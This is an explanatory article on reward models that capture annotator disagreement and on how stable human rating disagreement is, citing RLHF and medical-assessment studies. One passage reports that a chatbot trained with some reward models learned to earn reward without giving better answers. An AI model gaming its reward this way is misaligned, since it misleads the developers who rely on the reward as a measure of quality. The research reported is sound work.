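The standard reward model gives each response only one number, even when the developer trains it on every annotator's vote. Researchers have tried two kinds of replacement. Some models predict how widely opinions of a response vary, without information about who holds which opinion. Others model people or groups separately, so the same response can score high for one user and low for another.

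### Soft labels

The simplest change is to replace the majority label with a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose A. A 60/40 vote is then recorded as 0.6 instead of "A is better". Training on that share has the same effect as training on all 100 votes in the earlier example, so a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of about 0.41. Developers need several votes per pair but not the annotators' identities.

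Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that soft labels produce smaller gaps between rewards than majority labels. But a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only through the size of that gap, so it still cannot distinguish a nearly indifferent group of annotators from a deeply divided one.

Even with soft labels, a single score per response can lead to wrong predictions. In the earlier example, 60% of people ranked three responses A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, so A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C. To match those results, a Bradley-Terry model must score A 0.41 above both. B and C then have the same reward, so the model predicts an even split between them, although everyone prefers B. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *MiCRo* that when groups have different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry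 model keeps some error no matter how flexible its reward function is.

### A mean and a spread for each response

The mean-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each response a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. Together they describe the values people place on the response as a bell curve. To predict a vote, the model in effect draws one value from A's curve and another from B's. The difference between the two draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². Response A wins if the difference is positive, so

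$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

Suppose A has a mean of 4 and B a mean of 3. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% of people will choose A. If both are 3, it predicts 59%. With the same means, a wider spread moves the prediction closer to 50%.

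This model can almost fit the three-response example if A has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, while B and C have means of 0 and −0.03 and standard deviations of 0.01. It then predicts that 60% of people prefer A to B, 61% prefer A to C and 98% prefer B to C. The wide curve for A makes sense because 60% of people rank A first and the rest rank it last.

Training needs only ordinary comparisons, without annotators' names or repeated votes on the same pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread of the model's predicted scores to represent hidden context, so it need not shrink as the dataset grows. The spread could still come from either firm differences between people or inconsistent choices.

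They summarize the effect of hidden context across a whole dataset with

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of the squared spreads}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the text of the response explains all the variation in value. To test the measure, they used a dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. The model received no information about which instruction applied. Its *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness part, 0.77 on the harmlessness part and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value indicates that the measure detected the mixture. But this was a large, deliberate difference in instructions across a dataset, which should be easier to detect than a dispute over one response.

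Zhang and colleagues adapted the mean-variance model to use ties and strengths of preference, which the original version ignores. Their model counts a difference between draws of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It also allows the draws for A and B to be correlated, because annotators tend to give similar responses similar values. Without that correlation, the example with means of 4 and 3 gives these predictions, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding:

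| Predicted vote | Both standard deviations 1 | Both standard deviations 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 36% | 45% |
| A slightly better | 28% | 9% |
| Tie | 22% | 9% |
| B slightly better | 11% | 8% |
| B significantly better | 4% | 28% |

In the last column, most people have a strong preference, but they disagree about which response is better. Strength ratings can therefore help distinguish a divided group from a nearly indifferent one.

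### Histograms and diffusion models

A bell curve has only one peak. If 60% of people give a response a 5 and 40% give it a 1, the mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is about 2. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation peaks at 3.4 and puts 39% of ratings between 2.5 and 4.5, although nobody gave a rating in that range.

A categorical model predicts a histogram instead. Zhang and colleagues trained one on annotators' individual helpfulness scores, so it outputs a probability for each score from 1 to 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues' version can learn from comparisons alone. It uses a fixed set of evenly spaced values, *u*₁ to *uₙ*, and calculates

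$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sum_{u_i > u_j} p(u_i \mid A)\, p(u_j \mid B) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} p(u_i \mid A)\, p(u_i \mid B)$$

The first sum covers every combination in which A has the higher value, and the second gives A half of the ties. If everyone gives B a 3, the two-peaked response above should win 60% of the votes. The histogram still shows that the other 40% of annotators strongly dislike it.

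Developers who use a histogram have to choose the possible scores in advance. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Diffusion Reward Models* with a technique best known from image generators. During training, they add random noise to a response's score, and a small neural network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy score and a language model's representation of the prompt and response.

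To score a new response, the researchers start with a random number and remove the estimated noise in ten steps, which produces one plausible score. They repeat this with different starting numbers until they have 32 scores. If similar responses in the training data received either very high or very low scores, the 32 scores can form two clusters. The researchers don't have to specify how many clusters there are or where they lie.

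The researchers trained the main version on 569,000 examples scored for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, and a second version on 273,000 comparisons. Because the comparisons have no scores, the researchers set the target for each preferred response one point above the target for the rejected one. The distance between any peaks in the second version therefore partly reflects this choice.

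Wang, He and colleagues compared the predictions of the diffusion model's main version with annotators' individual ratings in HelpSteer2. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far predicted scores would have to move, on average, to match the actual ones. For helpfulness, it was 0.80 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same histogram for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model again had the smaller Wasserstein distance, but the baseline did slightly better on two other measures. Each response in this dataset had only three to five annotators, so the histograms of actual ratings are rough.

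Representing several peaks has not clearly helped these models pick the better response. The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data. But URM, a mean-variance model that can represent only one peak, averaged 66.1. A chatbot trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for chatbots trained with two single-score models.

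### Can the models find divisive responses?

If a reward model predicts disagreement well, developers can find disputed pairs of responses without paying several people to judge every pair. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct do this on 500 held-out pairs from each of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They also tested two larger reward models on MultiPref.

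They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing gives 0.5. For a single-score model, the disagreement score was higher when the two rewards were closer together. For a mean-variance model, it depended on the size of the spreads relative to the gap between the means. For the categorical model, it was the predicted probability of a 1 multiplied by the predicted probability of a 5.

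| Model | Preference accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Preference accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, single score | 65.1% | 0.49 | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron, single score | 63.8% | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Original mean-variance model | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
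| Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Categorical model | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The single-score models did no better than chance, even when training used every vote, probably in part because a small gap between scores is a better sign of a tie than of a dispute. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict combined scores gave an average gap of 0.86 when annotators agreed on a tie, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 1.57 when they agreed on a winner. A developer who looked for small gaps would mostly find pairs that nobody felt strongly about.

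Zhang and colleagues' distributional models detected diverging pairs with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65, modestly better than chance, and had about the same preference accuracy as the Bradley-Terry models. If the disagreement scores of diverging and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.65, a cutoff that catches half of the diverging pairs would also flag about 29% of the others. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs have strong preferences on both sides, so in a set of 1,000 pairs the developer would catch 75 of the 150 diverging pairs and wrongly flag about 250 others.

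A weak detector can still help people decide what to check first. Zhang and colleagues used the categorical model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores chatbots' answers, then read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused, and in eight the task was unclear. They did not report how common these cases were among the other prompts, so it is hard to say how much the ranking helped.

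The diffusion model seems to detect disagreement about as well. Wang, He and colleagues found that its predictions for helpfulness had several peaks for 55.5% of responses whose ratings differed by at least two points, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one. Treating several peaks as a sign of disagreement would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.59. The share with several peaks rose to 63.2% for responses that had received both low and high ratings. These figures are for single responses, so they are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' results for pairs.

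### Why comparisons cannot fix the scale

A mean-variance model trained only on choices has a further problem. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes none of its predictions. With means of 4 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, the formula gives

$$\Phi\left(\frac{4 - 3}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71)$$

After doubling, it gives

$$\Phi\left(\frac{8 - 6}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71)$$

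Both versions predict a 76% vote for A, so the votes cannot show whether the standard deviation is 1 or 2. Adding the same amount to every mean also leaves the predictions unchanged. A Bradley-Terry model's formula fixes the amount of noise, so only this shift in the means leaves its predictions unchanged.

Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices alone cannot show which question divides people more. Doubling the model's numbers for a question about taxes, while leaving those for a question about poetry alone, would leave every predicted vote unchanged. If all responses shared one scale, developers could tell which had the widest spread even without knowing the scale. A neural network limits such changes because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, but the votes themselves do not rule them out.

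Ratings of preference strength help fix the unit of reward. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a tie means that two responses' rewards differ by less than 0.5, so doubling every reward would make the model predict fewer ties. Individual scores from 1 to 5 also provide a fixed unit.

Fang and colleagues' remedy, from May 2026, is to ask whether a response is above each of two fixed levels, which they call anchors. Suppose that 84% of people judge a response to be above 2 and 50% judge it to be above 4. Because Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(0) is 0.5,

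$$\frac{\mu - 2}{\sigma} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mu - 4}{\sigma} = 0$$

The second equation gives a mean of 4, and the first then gives a standard deviation of 2. One anchor would not be enough, because if developers knew only that 84% of people put the response above 2, the mean could also be 3 with a standard deviation of 1, or 6 with a standard deviation of 4.

For any two anchors τ₁ and τ₂, with *z*₁ and *z*₂ as the points on the standard bell curve that match the two shares, the solution is

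$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

The answer depends on opinions following a bell curve. If 16% of people valued the response at 1, 34% at 3 and 50% at 5, there would still be 84% above 2 and 50% above 4. But the mean would be about 3.7 and the standard deviation about 1.5, and nobody could detect the mistake from two anchors alone.

Existing preference datasets mostly lack such judgments, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. They scored responses with an existing reward model or with AI judges, then set the anchors at a low and a high point in the score distribution. Each response therefore has one AI verdict (low, middle or high) rather than the share of people who placed it above each level. The new reward model has to estimate those shares from similar responses. The resulting spread may partly reflect how hard the AI verdicts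 are to predict, which need not match how much people disagree.

The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response. Among models trained on MultiPref, those with anchors scored 78% to 82%, compared with 73% for a mean-variance model without them, 72% for a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels, and 76% for one with majority labels. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, at least two of the three anchored versions scored slightly lower than the soft-label model, at 56.3% and 58.2% against 59.3%. The anchored versions did better on PPE-P when trained on other datasets.

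Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small chatbot. Its scores stayed high throughout training with the anchored models but soon fell with the majority-label and unanchored mean-variance models, as the chatbot learned to earn reward without giving better answers. The anchored models were also best at choosing one answer from several candidates.

In both tests, a larger reward model scored the answers, and no people took part. AI scorers had also supplied the anchors, so some of the improvement could come from similarities in how AI models score answers. The results are a good reason to try anchors, but they don't show that the predicted spread matches human disagreement. Collecting anchor judgments from several people per response would test that more directly.

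### Learning each user's preferences

Even a perfect histogram does not show which users would like a response. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, tried to infer this from each user's earlier choices. A neural network called the encoder turns several comparisons by the same user into a short list of numbers, *z*. The reward model then scores each response using the text and *z*, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability as before.

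In the earlier example, Omar and Ruth liked short answers and Ines liked detailed ones. An encoder could give Omar and Ruth similar values of *z* and Ines a different one, so a long answer would get a higher reward for Ines than for Omar or Ruth. Developers need to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not the person's name or background. A new user has to answer a few comparisons before the encoder can estimate their *z*.

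Because choices don't fix the scale of rewards, the model may give one user rewards of 100 and 50 and another user 2 and 1. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others. This average, a Borda count for a single person, puts all users on a scale from 0 to 1 but removes any evidence that one of them cares more than another.

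They tested the method on simulated users, some of whom always chose the response that an AI model had scored as more helpful, and others the one it had scored as more honest. With a version of Llama 2, the method was 76% accurate, compared with 47% for Bradley-Terry and 50% for a distributional model. But the researchers had removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so a model with one ranking for everyone could hardly do better than chance. Real people are also less consistent than the simulated users, and their preferences don't fall neatly into two types.

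Training can also produce a model that ignores *z*. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the text of a response is often enough to predict most choices. Training also penalizes encodings that move far from a standard distribution, and ignoring the user reduces that penalty to zero. With four types of simulated user, Poddar and colleagues' method failed this way at every penalty strength Kim and Kim tried. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as Bradley-Terry's.

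To diagnose the problem, Kim and Kim create an imaginary opposite of each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. If the encoder gives both the same *z*, it has learned nothing about what the user prefers. Among other changes, their repaired method trains the encoder to give opposites mirrored values of *z*. The method reached about 62% accuracy with four types of user and did not collapse in any of their tests. With two types, the improvement was only about one percentage point.

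A distributional model scored 57% to 58% with the four types of user, no better than Bradley-Terry. It can show that opinions vary but can't identify a particular user's opinion.

A smaller adjustment is possible when annotators differ mainly in how they use a scale. *PEBS* (2026) describes a method that fits separate calibration parameters for each annotator and pulls those parameters toward the group's values, so a few unusual judgments have less influence. The approach comes from the same psychometric tradition as the correction for strict raters. Recalibration can correct for severity or a habit of giving extreme scores. But if it only shifts and stretches a shared scale, it cannot represent one person preferring A and another preferring B.

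Some datasets do not record which choices came from the same person. For such data, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, look for the main ways in which preferred and rejected behaviors differ across all the comparisons. They treat each difference as a direction of preference and use a new user's answers to decide how much weight to give it. In a driving simulation, for example, people might differ in how much they care about speed and about avoiding collisions. They tested the method on simulated driving and robot tasks, so its value for chatbots is uncertain.

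### Mixtures and ensembles

A mixture model assumes that the votes come from several hidden groups, each with its own reward for every response. Shen and colleagues write the predicted share as

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_k(A) - r_k(B))}}$$

where *wₖ* is the weight of group *k*. Two groups with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can reproduce the three-response example almost exactly, because one can rank the responses A, B, C and the other B, C, A. Shen and colleagues let the weights depend on the prompt, since one group's views may matter more for a coding question than for a poem. They choose the number of groups, *K*, before training.

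A few choices by a user can then shift the weights. Suppose two groups start with equal weight, and the user makes a choice that one group's model gives a probability of 0.9 and the other's gives 0.3. The simplest version of their update multiplies each weight by the matching probability and rescales the results, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The system also learns from the updated weights which groups fit which contexts, so it can apply this to new prompts.

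The groups may not correspond to groups of people. For one training set, Shen and colleagues pooled HelpSteer2 comparisons based on different qualities of the responses, so a group could represent a preference for one quality over another. Such groups may be useful for personalization, but their weights should not be treated as estimates of how many people hold each view.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use an ensemble, a set of separate reward models with weights. Their aim is "pairwise calibration": if 60% of annotators prefer A, the reward models that rank A higher should have 60% of the total weight. They measure the error by

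$$\text{average of } (\text{weight for A} - \text{share of annotators for A})^2$$

If 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, a single reward model that always sides with the majority puts all the weight on A. Its squared error in predicting the share who prefer A is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Two models, one favoring A with a weight of 0.6 and the other favoring B with a weight of 0.4, have no error because they match the split.

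Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first model to soft labels, then train each new one on the differences between the ensemble's predictions and the actual vote shares, adjusting all the weights after each addition. They tested the method on three datasets of human votes and one of votes from AI models. On held-out prompts, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error possible for a single model that gives each pair one fixed winner. The improvement leveled off at about six models.

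This is a fairly weak comparison, since a soft-label Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60% share. An ensemble's advantage is that each member has a definite ranking, so a developer could train a separate chatbot with each one. The developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or select one at random in proportion to the weights.

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may not represent the real groups in a population. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison splits 50/50 in both populations, but B is nobody's favorite in the first and the favorite of half the people in the second. Anonymous votes on pairs would be the same for both, so an ensemble could match every vote share and still give people B far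 too often or too rarely. Full rankings would solve the problem in this example.

It would also help to record which votes came from the same annotator. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends preserving who disagrees with whom and on which items. Researchers can then test whether a model predicts both individual annotators' choices and the vote shares. Adding an anonymous identifier to each vote should take little effort during data collection, but reconstructing it later may be impossible.

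| Design | What the data must include | What the model outputs | What the output does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several votes per pair | One score per response, with gaps that reflect vote shares | Whether a close vote means indifference or division |
| Mean-variance | Comparisons, plus strength ratings or anchors to fix the scale | A mean and a spread per response | Two separate camps |
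| Categorical | Individual scores or comparisons | A histogram of scores | Who holds which opinion |
| Diffusion | Scores, or comparisons with assigned targets | A set of sampled scores, which may have several peaks | Who holds which opinion |
| Latent user | Several comparisons from each person | A score for each combination of response and user | The tastes of someone who has made no comparisons |
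| Mixture | Comparisons | A score from each hidden group, with group weights | Whether the groups correspond to real groups of people |
| Calibrated ensemble | Several votes per pair | Several rankings with weights | Which combination of groups produced the votes |

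## How much disagreement is stable

A reward model may correctly predict that 60% of people will choose response A and 40% response B. The developer still needs to know whether the same people would choose the same way next week. It may make sense to offer the two groups different chatbots if their preferences are stable, but if everyone wavers, there are no distinct groups to serve. A committee with scores of 4 and 7 for the same resident has a similar problem, because either supervisor might have given a different score on another day.

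One way to find out is to compare how much people disagree with each other and how much they disagree with their own earlier ratings:

$$\text{stable share} = 1 - \frac{\text{disagreement between two ratings by one person}}{\text{disagreement between ratings by two people}}$$

In both the earlier crowd of wavering annotators and the crowd of firm annotators, two people disagree 48% of the time. The wavering annotators change their own earlier choices equally often, so the stable share of their disagreement is zero. The firm annotators never change their choices, so all of their disagreement is stable. The same formula works for scores, with average squared differences in place of disagreement rates.

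### How the last trainee affects the next score

One view is that assessors are fallible and their scores shift with circumstances unrelated to the trainee. A randomized internet experiment in 2011 tested one such circumstance, the quality of the trainees an assessor has just watched. Of 41 senior physicians in England and Wales with experience of the mini-CEX, 20 scored videos of three good performances by first-year doctors and 21 scored videos of three poor ones. All 41 then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale.

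| Score for the borderline videos | After good performances | After poor performances |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | 33 of 60 (55%) | 15 of 63 (24%) |
| Borderline | 22 of 60 (37%) | 23 of 63 (37%) |
| Passing | 5 of 60 (8%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |
| Mean score | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The physicians were randomly assigned to which videos they saw first, so differences in expertise or values are unlikely to explain the gap. Many of them would probably have scored the same trainee differently if they had watched other trainees beforehand. On a ward, where supervisors have different recent experiences, this contrast effect would look like disagreement between them.

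But the first three videos and each physician's severity in scoring them together accounted for only 45% of the variation in scores for the borderline performances. The rest could include lasting differences in what physicians value, as well as other temporary influences.

A single earlier performance can be enough to change how a clinician rates the next one. In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) had 61 clinicians watch the same videos in different orders. A good performance averaged 5.01 after a poor one, compared with 4.36 without that contrast. A borderline performance averaged 2.96 after a good one, compared with 3.55 otherwise. The clinicians seemed to judge each trainee against an average of the recent ones.

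Their written comments also became more positive or negative, but the content did not show the same effect. Dr. Osei might therefore mention the frightened patient on any day, but treat the resident's silence as a serious failing only after a month with someone unusually gifted. If this result holds up, a committee can trust what supervisors noticed somewhat more than how harshly they judged it.

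The effect also appears in real exams, though smaller. Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, analyzed a UK clinical assessment and a set of short interviews at the University of Alberta. Candidates tended to score lower just after higher-scoring ones, and this explained up to 11% of the variance on some occasions. Differences in examiner severity alone would produce the opposite pattern, because a strict examiner gives consecutive candidates low scores.

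### Strict examiners and second viewings

Some differences between raters persist from one case to the next. *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors* distinguishes the "hawk-dove effect", a consistent tendency to score low or high, from more random rater error. According to *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, this effect accounted for 12% of the variability in one UK exam for physicians and 44% in an exam of communication skills, where differences in student ability accounted for only 10.3%.

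Annotators have habits too. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. One chose "neutral" most often, and another "contradiction". Habits like these show that a person's ratings are somewhat consistent across many items, but not whether the person would give any particular item the same rating again.

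To test that, researchers have to ask the same people to rate the same work twice. For *Serious Illness Conversation–Evaluation Exercise*, Ko, Ballard and colleagues (2020) filmed seven residents as each talked with a cancer patient about the patient's illness and wishes. Evaluators scored the recordings twice, three months apart. The recordings were the same both times, so any change in the scores came from the evaluators.

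Ko and colleagues calculated self-consistency as

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{evaluator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{trainee}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluator} \times \text{trainee}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{evaluator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{trainee}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluator} \times \text{trainee}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Self-consistency was 0.795 for the total score, so about 20% of the variance was specific to one viewing. The other 80% includes real differences between trainees as well as any stable disagreement between evaluators, so it doesn't show what share of the disagreement was stable. If trainees differ a lot, self-consistency will be high even when evaluators have no lasting disagreements.

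The stable share of the disagreement can be estimated by removing the trainee variance. The study gives an agreement coefficient, *A*, for the average score of seven evaluators. The trainees' share of the variance in a single evaluator's scores is then

$$t = \frac{A}{7 - 6A}$$

For the total score, *A* is 0.605 and *t* is about 0.18. The other 82% of the variance is disagreement between evaluators, and 20.5 points of it are specific to one viewing. The stable share is therefore 1 − 0.205/0.82, or about 75%. The same calculation for each part of the form gives these rough estimates:

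| Part of the form | Self-consistency | Agreement, average of seven | Estimated stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication basics | 0.477 | 0.822 | 13% |
| Introducing advance care planning | 0.661 | 0.523 | 61% |
| Learning about the patient | 0.763 | 0.526 | 73% |
| Planning | 0.692 | 0.596 | 63% |
| Total score | 0.795 | 0.605 | 75% |

These estimates are very uncertain because there were so few residents and evaluators. The confidence interval for the total score's agreement coefficient alone would allow a stable share anywhere from about 49% to 79%. Still, a good part of the disagreement over total scores probably lasted three months. Communication basics, which includes showing empathy and asking open questions, is a surprising exception. Evaluators agreed fairly well about which residents were better at it, and most of the remaining disagreement did not last.

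Experts can also be inconsistent when they diagnose borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on breast biopsies with atypia, abnormal cells that can be hard to classify. Pathologists' agreement on these cases was only 48%. When the same pathologists reviewed the same biopsies again, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 53% of the time.

### Annotators without settled preferences

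Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have a preference at all before they decide how to combine or represent annotators' views. They distinguish four types of response, illustrated here with scores that one person gave the same answer on different occasions:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Suggested treatment |
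|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating cautiously |
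| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or is not paying attention | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may still be forming | A response that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

They propose four tests of consistency:

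- **Over time:** does the annotator rate the same item similarly in a later session?
- **Across wordings:** do two versions of the same question get similar ratings?
- **Across orders:** does the choice stay the same when the two responses swap places?
- **Across items:** does the annotator take a coherent position on different items about the same value?

An annotator can pass all these tests and still answer a different question from the one the developer intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is consistent, but their ratings are not comparable with those of someone who takes it to mean "supportive".

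The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical response to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

These figures do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings. They also relied on their own judgment of whether someone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and classified all 18 cases of generic content as non-attitudes. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting are odd, but a contrast effect could have contributed if the annotator had just seen much better or worse responses.

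Their broader figure for PRISM is harder to interpret. Of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, they counted 136 as inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 had identical responses, so the annotator may have had a good reason to change the score in the other 71.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using three pairs of requests they considered equivalent from PluriHarms, Li and colleagues' dataset of harm ratings. Within these pairs, 70.8% of people's ratings differed by no more than 15 points on a 100-point scale, while 16.7% differed by more than 30.

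Two of these pairs suggest different explanations. Both versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app had an average rating of about 49, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. The differences went in both directions, as one would expect from unsettled judgments. Two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65. Annotators may have thought the first, which mentioned a rapid increase in reactivity, was more dangerous.

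*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) more directly tests the choices that reward models learn from. Participants compared two AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

Participants favored the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 74% of comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Strength ratings may therefore help identify settled preferences, although with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The right baseline for random answers is not 50%, because participants could also choose "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

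Leaving ties aside, different groups could produce a repeat rate of 68%. If everyone chose their usual favorite 80% of the time, the rate would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. It would also be 68% if 36% of choices were completely firm and the other 64% were coin flips:

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

A developer would want to keep the firm choices in the second group and drop the random ones, but every choice in the first group contains some information. Even a third session would not distinguish the groups, because both would give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases.

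Another experiment tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare AI answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected.

This is good evidence that written reasons can be unreliable, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to separate perspectives from errors. It is weaker evidence that the choices were unstable, because the swap came after participants had chosen. They might well have made the same choice if Wu had shown them both answers again, and some of their explanations did fit the answer they had originally picked.

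Wu also reversed some labels before training reward models. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Annotators are probably least consistent on pairs with small gaps, but an annotator who wavers would reverse only about half of them, so the damage in practice should be smaller.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and that the more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Inconsistent annotators therefore seem to bias the results toward lower harm ratings, and adding more people like them would not fix this.

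The basis for the published 18.6% is unclear. The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% may be the sum of the two counts (28 of 150 is 18.7%), or it may refer to a smaller set of prompts.

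Some majority verdicts would change no matter which annotators Ghafouri and colleagues removed. Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, and planned to take 64% from the middle three of 11 harm levels. If 52 out of 100 people call a request harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority for the opposite verdict about 27% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the two halves with the full group but did not report a comparison with random halves.

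Their measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so they looked at how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

Suppose one annotator rates three privacy requests 10, 50 and 90, because the first is harmless and the last would expose someone's medical records. Another rates all three 80. If the two annotators' ratings vary by the same amount across the whole dataset, the first will count as less consistent, even though they may have read the requests more carefully.

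The link between consistency and high harm ratings could arise partly because ratings close to 100 have little room to vary, so a theme full of dangerous requests will tend to look consistent. The random sets correct for people who use a narrow range throughout, but not for a theme in which nearly every rating is close to the top.

The changed verdicts therefore show that the result depends on who is on the panel, but not that the removed annotators were wrong or lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that background and personality explained almost none of the variation in annotators' inconsistency, so developers could not screen for it with a questionnaire about those traits.

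### Conditions that affect everyone

Temporary influences tend to average out if they push different raters in different directions. This may not happen if many annotators are tired or distressed at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the probability that the training data favor one response as an average over the states *s* in which annotators work:

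$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[p_s(A \succ B)\right]$$

Suppose annotators choose A 50% of the time when rested and 75% of the time when exhausted, perhaps because A is shorter. If 40% of the votes come from exhausted people, the result is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.6$$

This can also produce a 60/40 split. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would only make the developer more confident in the 60%, even though rested annotators have no preference between the answers.

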